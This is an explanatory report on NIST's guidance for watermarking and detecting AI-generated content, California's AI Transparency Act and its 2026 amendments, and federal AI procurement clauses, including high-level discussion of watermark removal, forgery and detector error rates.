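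NIST says that some versions of text watermarking may degrade the text, but it also lists one designed to be free of distortion. It uses a secret random key to determine which token the model picks. To test quality, NIST suggests human ratings or scores from another language model.

### Images and sound

Images offer more room for a watermark than text does. The simplest method changes the least significant bit of selected pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a pixel might go from 200 to 201, which nobody would notice. But this watermark is easy to destroy, and ordinary compression or cropping may do it by accident.

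Other methods spread the signal across the whole image. They can slightly change the balance between the coarse and fine patterns that make up the image, called spatial frequencies. A watermark can change the balance of pitches in a sound in the same way. Such watermarks can still fail if someone crops or rotates an image, and in some cases if they resize it.

Many image generators start with random noise and refine it into a picture. The developer can put a pattern into the initial noise, and someone with access to the model can work backwards from the picture to recover the pattern. Developers can also train one neural network to add a watermark and usually a second one to recognise it. Google DeepMind's SynthID does this for images, audio and video. Google DeepMind also uses the name SynthID for a text watermark, which NIST describes as similar to other text methods that don't rely on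 machine learning.

Every watermark can hold only a limited amount of information. The simplest show only that a watermark is present. Others have room for a model's name or an identifier that leads to a longer record. Repeating the same information throughout an image makes it harder to erase but leaves less room for anything else. Altering the image more heavily creates more room but causes visible damage.

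Developers also have to decide who can detect the watermark. If only the developer can detect it, everyone else depends on the developer's detection service, and someone with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's service. If anyone can detect it, checking is easy, but an attacker can keep altering a picture and checking it until the watermark disappears.

### Removal and forgery

By 2024, researchers had found ways to remove most kinds of watermark. NIST describes a proof, confirmed in several experiments, that an image watermark can be reliably removed if it changes the original pixels only slightly. The proof doesn't cover watermarks built into the generation process, such as patterns in the initial noise. Researchers have removed those too, but they needed either extensive access to the detector or a large collection of marked images.

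Several mathematical results show that an attacker can in principle defeat any text watermark. In simplified form, if an attacker can keep changing a text without making it worse, the text will eventually have little connection to the original word choices, and so will retain little of the watermark. This requires an attacker who can preserve the text's quality, and someone who could do that perfectly might not need the watermarked model in the first place. NIST therefore treats these results as limits that depend on their assumptions, and accepts that a text watermark may be secure in some circumstances.

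Forgery is the opposite problem, where someone adds a watermark to content that shouldn't have one. In one set of experiments, attackers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to another company's model 80% of the time. Forged image watermarks reduced detectors' performance by around 5% to 20%, depending on the method. A forger could make a company appear responsible for illegal images, or make a genuine photograph appear to be AI-generated.

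A watermark's resistance to removal can help a forger. Suppose a company's chatbot writes a notice that a bridge is safe, and somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe". A good text watermark survives the edit because it has to survive small edits. The detector then correctly reports that the text came from the company's model, although the model didn't write "unsafe". A digital signature would no longer verify after the same edit, which is a good reason to use both, as NIST suggests for images.

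Audio and video watermarks had received less study. Early work suggested that audio watermarks withstand the kinds of distortion they were trained on but are much less robust to others, and that they aren't secure against deliberate attacks. These findings all date from 2024 or earlier, and NIST said it was still unclear how much the effort required for an attack would deter real attackers.

### Models that people run themselves

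Watermarks usually come from software that runs alongside or after a model, not from the model's weights. Users of a hosted service can't change that software, but users of an open-weight model can edit the code and switch the watermark off, usually without retraining anything. Even if a developer has trained the model itself to add a watermark, NIST says that a limited amount of further training may remove that behavior. It lists weights that inherently produce watermarked output as a subject for research.

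A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that content is authentic. Suppose a website has 10,000 synthetic images, 8,000 of them came from services that add watermarks, and the watermark survives in 90% of those. Detectors would find 7,200 images and miss 2,800. The missed images would probably include a large share of the most harmful ones, because people who want to deceive others have a reason to choose tools that don't add watermarks.

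Watermarks are still useful for the other 7,200 images. Most people who share a synthetic image aren't trying to hide its origin, and a platform could label these images automatically. But if it presented every unmarked image as real, it would help the people it most needs to stop, those who deliberately hide an image's origin.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Some detectors look for evidence in the content itself. A fake face may have mismatched earrings or eye reflections. Other traces are invisible to people, such as an unusual mix of spatial frequencies or the absence of the faint noise pattern that a camera sensor leaves. Text detectors may measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Instead of relying on hand-picked clues, many detectors use a neural network that learns its own from labelled examples.

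Detectors do best on content from the generators they were trained on, but a person checking a picture rarely knows which generator, if any, produced it. NIST reports the following results, mostly from studies published between 2022 and 2024. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector gives a random synthetic item a higher score than a random authentic one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

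| Content | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Images from unfamiliar generators | Accuracy of 61–70% in one study and 50–62% in another |
| Video | Accuracy of 62–99% and AUC of 82–98%, depending on the method and data |
| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% |
| Short texts | Little better than chance in several studies |
| Texts of about 750 words | AUC of about 90%; at least about 80% after paraphrasing for the best detectors |

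The wide ranges matter more than the highest scores. A buyer who sees 99% for a video detector needs to know whether it was tested on compressed clips from unfamiliar generators or clean clips from a generator in its training data. Both generators and detectors have changed since these studies, so the table shows the field as it was when NIST wrote the report.

Text detectors have wrongly flagged English writing by non-native speakers as AI-generated more often than writing by native speakers. A person with a model's weights can also train the model to evade a particular detector. In some experiments, this training reduced the performance of several detectors to chance or below.

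People don't reliably recognize AI-generated content either. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified between 61% and 100% of answers, depending on the language and subject. Another study that year found that people judged text no better than chance, and a 2024 study found much the same for images, audio and video.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even when a detector scores well in tests, about half of the items it flags can still be authentic. Suppose a platform checks a million items, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. Its detector flags 95% of the synthetic items (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic ones. It therefore flags 9,500 synthetic items and 9,900 of the 990,000 authentic ones, so only about 49% of its 19,400 flags are correct.

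The result depends on how common synthetic content is. The table uses the same detector and the same million items.

| Synthetic share | Synthetic items flagged | Authentic items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. When 1% of items are synthetic, the detector classifies 98.96% of all items correctly, but a program that labeled everything authentic would get 99% right without detecting any synthetic content. Many tests use roughly equal numbers of real and fake items, and on such a set about 99% of this detector's flags would be correct.

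Wrong flags can do serious damage. NIST mentions students whom schools wrongly accused of cheating because of text detectors. Some researchers therefore prefer to fix the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report how many synthetic items the detector still catches. At that rate, the platform would wrongly flag only 99 items. Even if the detector caught only half of the synthetic items, 98% of its flags would be right.

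Text watermarks have an advantage here because the developer can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. If a detector flags only scores above 4 and its assumptions hold, it would flag about 31 of 990,000 unmarked texts by chance. For detectors that rely on traces, developers have to estimate the rate from test data, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the data resemble what people post.

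Base rates also affect how someone should act on a flag. If one item in a hundred is synthetic overall but half of the flagged items are, a platform could reasonably use the detector to choose items for human review, but deleting every flagged item automatically would be reckless.

### How NIST proposes to test the techniques

NIST describes three kinds of watermark test, which measure how accurately a detector finds the watermark in unmodified content, how well the watermark survives ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and how much it reduces the content's quality. Evaluators should also judge the content's quality after an attack, because an attacker gains little from removing a watermark if doing so ruins the picture.

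Test data for a detector should resemble the content it will be used on, including its languages, subjects, compression and length. It should also include output from generators that the detector wasn't trained on. NIST also warns that a defence may hold against one set of attacks and fail against another, as the Center's hijacking tests showed for AI agents. In some cases evaluators can use a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that changes smaller than a certain size won't make the detector misclassify an image, though it doesn't cover larger changes.

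NIST doesn't set a minimum score for detectors. It says that whether an AUC of 0.95 is sufficient depends on the use and on which errors do the most harm. That is correct, but it leaves a school or a newspaper to choose its own minimum, probably without the expertise to do so.

### NIST's own evaluations

NIST runs a programme called GenAI in which some teams build generators and others build detectors to identify the generators' output. It launched a pilot for text in April 2024. Generator teams used their systems to summarise sets of articles on given topics, and detector teams had to tell these summaries from human ones.

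*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found no overall winner between generators and detectors. Some generators could deceive most detectors, while some detectors could catch the output of almost every generator. The detectors improved over three rounds of testing, but the number of detector teams fell from eleven to eight to six, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out.

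Besides AUC, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a detector gives and the right answer (1 for AI-generated, 0 for human). A detector can do perfectly on AUC and still give misleading probabilities. If it gives every human summary a 1% chance of being AI-generated and every AI summary a 3% chance, it ranks them all correctly, so its AUC is perfect. But anyone who took the percentages at face value would conclude that people had written everything. Its Brier score on the AI summaries would be 0.97², or about 0.94, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

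In the pilot's first round, one detector gave scores at or very near zero both to human summaries and to those from NIST's GPT-3.5 baseline. For some pairs of generator and detector, the AUC was 0.5 or lower, which is no better than chance. The Brier score on AI summaries for these pairs was at least 0.99, which means the detector rated them as almost certainly written by people.

The pilot was also easier than ordinary use in that Iyer and colleagues included only summaries written entirely by people or entirely by AI, whereas many real texts are a mixture. The *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) similarly excluded pictures that people had merely enhanced with AI, for example by sharpening them or adjusting the contrast. That keeps the scoring unambiguous, but a newspaper would often have to decide about such pictures.

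NIST lists an image watermark challenge for 2026, with an October launch, that covers both embedding and detecting watermarks. The challenge's web page still listed the evaluation plan as coming soon, and the programme's image and audio challenges as upcoming. If NIST tests several methods against the same attacks, buyers will be able to compare them directly, which separate studies don't allow because each uses its own attacks and images.

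### What readers make of a label

A detector or a signed record helps the public only if someone turns the result into a label that people understand. NIST cites a study in which provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media. But when a label marked that information as incomplete or false, people trusted even honest media less than they would have without a label.

Given that finding, readers might distrust the genuine flood photograph if the social network damaged its record and then displayed a warning that the record was incomplete.

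An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made a picture, but viewers may also need to know whether the picture is likely to mislead them. A real photograph of last year's flood is harmful if it carries today's date, while a synthetic illustration of a heart valve may be harmless. NIST recommends no standard label because researchers, companies and civil society groups had reached little agreement on what works.

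### Abuse images

NIST devotes a separate part of the report to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to intimate images of real people made without their consent. A label does little for the victims, who are still humiliated even if everyone knows the image is synthetic. The report therefore focuses on stopping people from making and spreading such images.

Developers can remove abusive images from training data, block requests and block outputs. Platforms can share hashes of known abusive images to recognise repeat uploads. All of these measures have gaps. Filters for child abuse material don't transfer easily to intimate images of adults, because the picture rarely shows whether the person consented. Removing abusive images from training data may not be enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from innocent pictures to produce abusive ones.

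An offender could add a false AI watermark to an image of real abuse to make investigators less likely to look for the victim. Red-teaming is also legally risky, because a successful test may produce illegal material, and NIST notes that companies have no legal immunity for this work.

### What commenters asked for

Four civil society groups raised different objections to the April 2024 draft. In its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the draft's account of individual techniques but wanted a plan for using them together across many platforms. The group warned that errors could multiply at that scale, and that tools designed for English might wrongly flag other people's speech. It asked for a continuing process involving developers, platforms, researchers and users. The final report acknowledges that coordination is needed but doesn't set up such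 a process or assign anyone to lead it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also counted at least eight calls for more research in the draft and asked who would give independent researchers the data. Outsiders need the companies' help to measure how often platforms lose provenance records or how often people forge watermarks. The final report lists many research topics but doesn't specify which companies should open their data.

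Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and media organisations, asked for a fuller, separate treatment of signed metadata. The final version has one, which discusses stolen keys and untrusted certificates. The group also wanted NIST to measure how much real content carries false labels or doctored watermarks. NIST added a similar item to its research topics, but only for watermarks. It didn't take up a request to discuss how people could prove they are human while protecting their privacy.

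The Future of Privacy Forum was one of two groups that concentrated on privacy. Its *NIST AI 100-4, Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) pointed out that provenance data can expose personal information to people who were never meant to see it, though it can also help enforce privacy rules by showing who has handled a file. The record of the flood photograph might reveal where the photographer was standing and when, which would be useful to an editor checking the picture but dangerous if the photographer were working under a hostile government. The group wanted more research into verifying a file's history without revealing so much.

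The World Privacy Forum (2024) argued that technical controls might not be enough without legal ones. It cited an analysis by the human rights organisation WITNESS, which found that governments could use C2PA to make journalists identify themselves. C2PA recommends that recording be optional, but NIST concedes that nobody can enforce this. The forum also criticised the draft for leaving out biometric data, such as face prints, that could end up in the metadata. The main text of the final report mentions biometrics only as security checks that synthetic content might fool.

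The World Privacy Forum also objected to using informal standards, developed outside the ethical rules of recognised standards bodies, as ready-made foundations for formal ones. The objection is clearly relevant to C2PA, because an industry-led group wrote the specification and is seeking to have it adopted through the International Organization for Standardization. Companies that make cameras and editing software know what is feasible, and a specification they refused to use would be worthless. But the forum reasonably argues that someone else should test the system and check whether the measurements used to judge it are reliable.

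## California's law requiring marks on AI-generated content

No general federal law requires companies to mark the pictures their AI systems produce, and NIST's report on synthetic content is only advice. California made marking mandatory with the California AI Transparency Act, which its legislature passed in 2024 as Senate Bill (SB) 942. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes a three-step plan in which AI developers label AI content as fake, camera and phone makers label much real content as real, and large platforms show those labels online.

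Lawmakers have amended the act three times, so descriptions from before October 2026 include duties that no longer exist.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Original start date, which Assembly Bill (AB) 853 postponed in 2025 |
| August 2, 2026 | AI developers' duties begin |
| September 30, 2026 | SB 1000 rewrites those duties with immediate effect, and the governor signs AB 2713, which revises the platforms' duties |
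| January 1, 2027 | Duties begin for large platforms and for sites that host AI models |
| January 1, 2028 | Duties begin for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders |
| January 1, 2029 | A temporary exemption for assistive technology ends |

### What AI developers must do

The act's term for a developer, "covered provider", originally meant anyone who produced a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A student who puts a small image generator online for Californians now has the same basic duties as Google. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment, which had covered television and films, to only video games without user-generated content.

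The marking duties apply to images, video and audio, but not text. Committee staff thought it "far less clear" how anyone should watermark text.

SB 942 provided for two kinds of mark. Developers had to offer a manifest disclosure, a label that people can see or hear, but only as an option. They had to include a latent disclosure, which is hidden in the file for software to read. SB 1000 dropped the manifest disclosure and kept the latent one. The latent disclosure must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.

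Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from. Both points are fair, but the option to add a visible label probably did little against deception, because someone who wants to deceive others wouldn't choose it. Dropping it makes viewers depend more on platforms, which don't have to display the hidden information until January 2027.

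Developers don't have to mark a "minor modification". The June 2026 version of the bill listed changes such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, adjusting colour and converting a file to another format. Committee staff warned that someone could feed a real photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for an AI watermark. The exclusion makes this kind of forgery a little harder because it lets developers leave such images unmarked, though it doesn't require them to.

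Assistive technology was harder to deal with. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS may speak through an AI voice, and that marking it could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Until 2029, the final law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology, with a $50,000 penalty for developers who falsely claim the exemption. From 2029, the hidden disclosure must indicate whether a system is of this kind. That would address the concern about misrepresentation but worsen the one about privacy, because software could read the speaker's likely disability from the file.

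### The checking tool and the licence terms

Each developer must also provide a free tool for checking whether its own system created or altered a file. Users can upload the file or give its web address. SB 942 called this an "AI detection tool", and SB 1000 renamed it a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool can work by reading the developer's mark, without having to recognise AI content in general.

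More developers must now offer such a tool because the law no longer sets a minimum number of users. SB 1000 lets a developer point users to a suitable third-party tool instead. If many developers chose the same one, a single check could cover all their systems. Developers may also limit access to prevent malicious use, such as repeated checks by someone trying to remove a watermark.

Other companies often license a model and build their own products on it. Under SB 942, a developer that learned a licensee had removed the marking capability had to revoke the licence. Morrison Foerster describes a more gradual process under SB 1000. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report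 back. If it doesn't, the developer reports it to the state's Attorney General. An unmarked product can stay online for a week after the developer finds out, even if everyone meets the deadlines.

Developers have no duty to check whether licensees have switched off the marks. The trade group TechNet still complained that the bill left developers to police their customers, and wanted licensees to be held directly responsible. With open-weight models, however, thousands of people can download the weights without giving a name, so the developer will rarely know of an identifiable licensee who has switched off the marks, and the process will rarely start.

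### Hosting sites, platforms and cameras

AB 853 partly fills this gap. According to AGORA's summary, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), it bars sites that host generative AI systems from distributing ones that don't comply. This covers the sites where people find open models, but a person can still download a compliant model and remove the marking code.

A "large online platform" is a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or standalone search engine that had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months (Mayer Brown, 2025). *AB 2713* (GovBuddy, 2026) contains the current duties of these platforms. They must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, indicate whether it identifies the content as coming from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove it, "to the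 extent technically feasible". These duties apply only to data that complies or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

The earlier text let platforms satisfy the inspection duty by offering a download of the content with its data attached. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) reports that copyright owners had privately worried about piracy. The new text lets platforms offer the data without the content, in a format that people can't easily attach to other content. Without that restriction, a forger could download a real photograph's data and add it to a fake one.

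The Governor of California's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new laws. The ban in AB 2713 is much narrower, since it applies to large platforms that act knowingly and not to an ordinary person who deletes a watermark from a picture.

Makers of capture devices, such as cameras, phones and voice recorders, must embed a hidden disclosure by default and let users choose whether to include it. The rule covers devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028, so older cameras will keep producing unmarked photographs for years.

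### Penalties

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. Each day counts as a separate violation, according to Mayer Brown, and the state's lawyers can also recover their fees. A developer that ignored one duty for a year would owe 365 × $5,000, or about $1.8 million. That would ruin the student, but a company with billions in revenue might hardly notice it and would probably worry more about a court order or bad publicity.

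Mayer Brown says the daily rule applies to developers, platforms and device makers, but it doesn't list hosting sites. It is therefore less clear what a site would owe for offering a model that doesn't comply.

### "Technically feasible" and "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) required each disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A developer's technical burden depends on these two phrases. SB 1000 extended the first to cover tampering as well as removal.

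It would be hard to meet this standard with signed metadata alone, because uploads and screenshots often remove it, while a watermark in the pixels has little room for names and dates. The link to a permanent website means the watermark could hold just an identifier, and a web page could hold the rest. A developer that makes a billion images a day would need about 3.7 trillion identifiers over ten years. An identifier of 42 bits is long enough for that, whereas spelling out a ten-letter company name would take about 80 bits.

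Even then, "extraordinarily difficult" is a high standard. Committee staff wrote in 2026 that people can strip watermarks "relatively easily" with screenshot tools, compression software and image editors. That claim is too broad, since sturdier watermarks are harder to remove, but NIST's report describes removal attacks, so few developers could safely promise that their watermark is permanent.

The feasibility clause is supposed to protect them, but what is feasible for one company may not be feasible for another. If Google has a watermark that survives screenshots and a small company's doesn't, a prosecutor could argue that Google's product proves a better mark is feasible. The small company could reply that Google's method is secret, or that it can't license the method. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if a good method were free for anyone to use.

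It is also unclear whether cost can excuse a company from marking its content. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the version that took effect in August required the hidden information only where "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 dropped "reasonable", so a company that could mark its videos only by doubling the computing cost may have lost its best defense. Summaries of SB 1000 also attach the feasibility clause to the duty to include a disclosure. If a court decided that the clause no longer limits the durability requirement, a developer could mark every file with the best method available and still be in breach. A court would probably avoid that result, since lawmakers seldom intend to require something impossible.

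How hard a mark is to remove can also change over time. A mark that takes an expert a week to remove in August may take anyone a minute in October if somebody publishes a free program for it. The developer would then have to switch to a better mark or show that none was feasible.

### What a test would look like

Software can fairly easily check whether a disclosure follows a published format by reading the file and looking for the required fields. Durability is harder to check because the act doesn't specify which edits a mark must survive, how often it must survive them or who should run the test. No federal document supplies these details, since NIST's report on synthetic content sets no passing score for its watermark tests.

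A state laboratory could begin by testing whether marks survive the minor modifications listed in the bill. Lawmakers wrote the list to define which changes need no mark, but it is also a sensible set of everyday edits for testing existing marks. Suppose the laboratory makes 1,000 images with a developer's system, applies one edit to each and runs them through the developer's tool, which detects the mark in 970. The survival rate is 97%, with a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03/1,000), or about half a percentage point. If each of three edits had the same effect independently, 0.97³, or about 91%, of the marks would survive all three.

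So the measurement is easy to make, but it doesn't show whether 91% is good enough. A mark that survives accidental damage may also still be easy to remove on purpose. To test that, the laboratory would need a red team and a measure of effort, such as the skill and time that the easiest successful attack takes.

The developer has the best access to its own system but an obvious interest in passing a test. An outside laboratory could test any public system without special access by generating its own images, so there is little reason to rely on the developer's word. A court would still have to interpret the results, and the first cases may set the standard.

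### One picture from the generator to a social network

In a hypothetical example set in February 2027, a man in Sacramento uses Larkspur, an image generator covered by the law, to make a picture of a fire at a chemical plant. He crops it in an ordinary photo editor, takes a screenshot on his phone and posts the screenshot on a large social network.

| Step | Who has a duty | How to prove a breach |
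|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | Larkspur's developer must embed a durable hidden disclosure and offer a checking tool | Generate new pictures and run them through the tool |
| Cropping it | Neither the man nor the maker of the editor, if the editor doesn't use generative AI | Crop many test pictures to see whether Larkspur's marks are too fragile |
| Taking the screenshot | Nobody, since the phone maker's duty starts in 2028 and may not cover screenshots at all | The same test with screenshots |
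| Posting it | The platform must detect and show standard provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | Upload a marked file, check what the platform displays, download it and compare |

The screenshot is a new file without Larkspur's signed metadata, so the platform won't find any. Larkspur's watermark may still be in the pixels, but the platform can ignore it if the watermark is Larkspur's own invention and doesn't work with any widely adopted specification. Viewers would then see the image of the burning plant without a label, and perhaps nobody would have broken the law.

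The result could be different if the watermark pointed to a stored record in a standard format, as the C2PA specification allows. AB 2713 covers data "otherwise associated with" content as well as data embedded in it or attached to it, and the state could argue that this includes a record the platform can reach through the watermark. The platform might answer that it can't run every developer's watermark reader on every upload, and a court would have to decide.

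Becker worried that developers would use marks that platforms had no duty to read, and he wanted SB 1000 to prevent this kind of mismatch. The new law requires disclosures to comply with, or work with, widely recognised industry standards. TechInformed notes that the August version already required developers to follow "widely accepted industry standards", so the effect of the new wording depends largely on how strictly courts read it.

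The unmarked picture on the social network is poor evidence against anyone, because it doesn't show where the mark was lost. Controlled tests are far better evidence. In a case against the platform, the state must also prove that the platform knowingly stripped the data. A platform could blame its failure in the first test on an old compression program, but it would struggle to claim ignorance after a letter from the Attorney General.

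### Whether companies comply

Evidence from before the law took effect was discouraging. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social networks, and only one gave users any warning that it wasn't real. None of this broke the California act, because the developers' duties hadn't begun and the platforms' duties start in 2027. One video is a very small sample, but a platform that routinely deletes metadata will probably treat other videos the same way.

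In *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, published about two weeks after the August start date, Gonzalez (2026) pointed to missing detection tools. This is one of the easiest failures to prove, since anyone can look for the free tool on a company's website. The number of developers that now comply is unconfirmed. SB 1000 has made counting harder, because no official list exists of everyone whose AI system Californians can use. A better audit would test a random sample of large and small systems and report separately whether each system's output has a mark, whether the mark survives common edits and whether the checking tool can read it.

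### The federal bill and the European rules

The COPIED Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would come closer to a federal standard. NIST would help develop standards for provenance information, watermarks and detection. Makers of tools for synthetic content would have to let users attach provenance information and take reasonable measures, where feasible, to keep it from being easily removed. The bill would also restrict the use of journalists' and artists' marked work to train AI without their consent.

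California's law is stricter than the federal bill in one way, since it requires developers to add the hidden mark whether or not the user wants it. But the federal bill would have NIST work on the standards that California's law lacks. Whether Congress has taken the bill any further is unconfirmed.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, as well as images, video and audio, in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Unlike California's law, the article explicitly takes account of cost and the state of the art. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company has far more to lose than under California's penalty of $5,000 a day.

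The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help companies show that they meet the duty. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was enough. A company in the EU can therefore point to specific measures, whereas one in California has only the statute's description of the qualities a mark must have.

California timed its August start date to coincide with Europe's. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that Becker called the coordination unprecedented. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European working group on marking describe their rules as aligned with California's. A company could use one marking system for images in both places, but in Europe it would also be expected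 to mark text.

### Challenges from Washington and the courts

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a growing tension over AI governance between California, which is passing new laws, and the White House, which prefers that the industry regulate itself. Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI policy told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. It is unconfirmed whether the task force or anyone else has challenged the transparency act.

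Courts have already blocked two other California laws on deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1000. One made platforms remove or label certain election content, and the other banned people from distributing some of it. The transparency act is probably easier to defend, because it doesn't stop anyone from posting a picture, and courts tend to be more lenient when a state makes companies disclose plain facts. A developer could still argue that the state is forcing it to speak, or that the law is too vague to follow. The vagueness argument would be stronger while nobody can tell a developer which test its watermark has to pass.

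## How voluntary guidance becomes binding through contracts and state laws

NIST can't make a company follow its documents, but they sometimes become binding when a federal agency writes one into a purchase contract, a state names one in a statute, or a judge uses one to decide whether a developer was careful. Even then, the document may have a much smaller role than NIST intended. A contract could require a seller to run the tests NIST recommends, or it could use a NIST list only to determine which subcontractors have duties.

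### Instructions to federal buyers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that bind agencies, not companies. On April 3, 2025, it published one on using AI and one on buying it. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, the memo on use requires extra care with "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's health or their access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, report any waivers publicly and stop using the ones that don't comply.

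An agency needs information from the seller to do much of this, so it has to write its own duties into its contracts. The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers that step. According to National Law Review, it applies to solicitations issued starting 180 days after its date, on September 30, 2025.

A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), went further and specified contract terms. Issued in December, it requires every new solicitation for a large language model to include terms on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and should, where practicable, add the terms to an existing contract before extending it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) set out the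 requirement in a letter on its own purchasing.

The two principles come from one of Trump's executive orders, not from NIST, but the mechanism would work equally well for a NIST document. If OMB told agencies to require tests that follow NIST AI 800-2, the draft practices on benchmarks, every company selling a language model to the government would have to read them within months. OMB could do this without a vote in Congress.

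### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services, so one GSA clause can affect much of the government. GSA released a first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026. The draft accompanied a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of ready-made contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

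Most of that draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), concerned data and intellectual property, but paragraph (i) gave the government the right to run automated tests at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system as configured for government users. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. The seller had to supply the tools to run them. The government didn't have to share the results with the seller, and it could keep the questions and methods secret.

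This secrecy has the same benefits and drawbacks as in NIST's own tests on private data, but more is at stake because a seller under this clause could lose a contract over an error in an answer key it never saw.

Another passage in the GSA draft said the system must not refuse a request because of its developer's "discretionary policies", which is in tension with NIST's advice on misuse. NIST AI 800-1 treats trained refusals as one of the safeguards developers should consider, and most refusals rest on the developer's own policy, since few laws list what a chatbot must decline. A related provision required that the government be able to use the system for any lawful purpose. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* connected that provision to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had led to a governmentwide ban on the company. Venable's *GSA Proposes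 Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that GSA later limited its licence to the work defined in the contract. It is unconfirmed whether GSA kept the ban on discretionary refusals.

GSA invited comments on a second draft in June through GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and issued the final clause on September 28. The changes were large:

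| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those where a language model will process government data | Those where a language model is a material feature, and takes in or produces government data directly |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to make the system truthful and nonpartisan | Detailed duties, including a ban on building in partisan judgments | Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective |
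| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No general ban, but limits on control by foreign governments | Preference for American systems, with disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Subcontractors | Seller answers for them | Duties depend on four roles that GSA defined | Duties depend on tasks listed by NIST, and on handling government data |

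All three versions of the clause include the right to run automated assessments. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version lists the same subjects for these assessments as the March draft, including ideological content, although GSA had by then removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles".

The subcontractor requirement in the last row of the table relies on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that a seller must pass the clause on to any subcontractor that handles government data while doing one of the tasks in Appendix A of the framework (design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring). This gives part of a voluntary framework contractual force, but only to help determine which subcontractors the clause covers. They don't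 have to follow the framework's recommendations for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The March draft came closer to requiring this by asking sellers for system documentation "consistent with" the framework, though only if they already had suitable documents.

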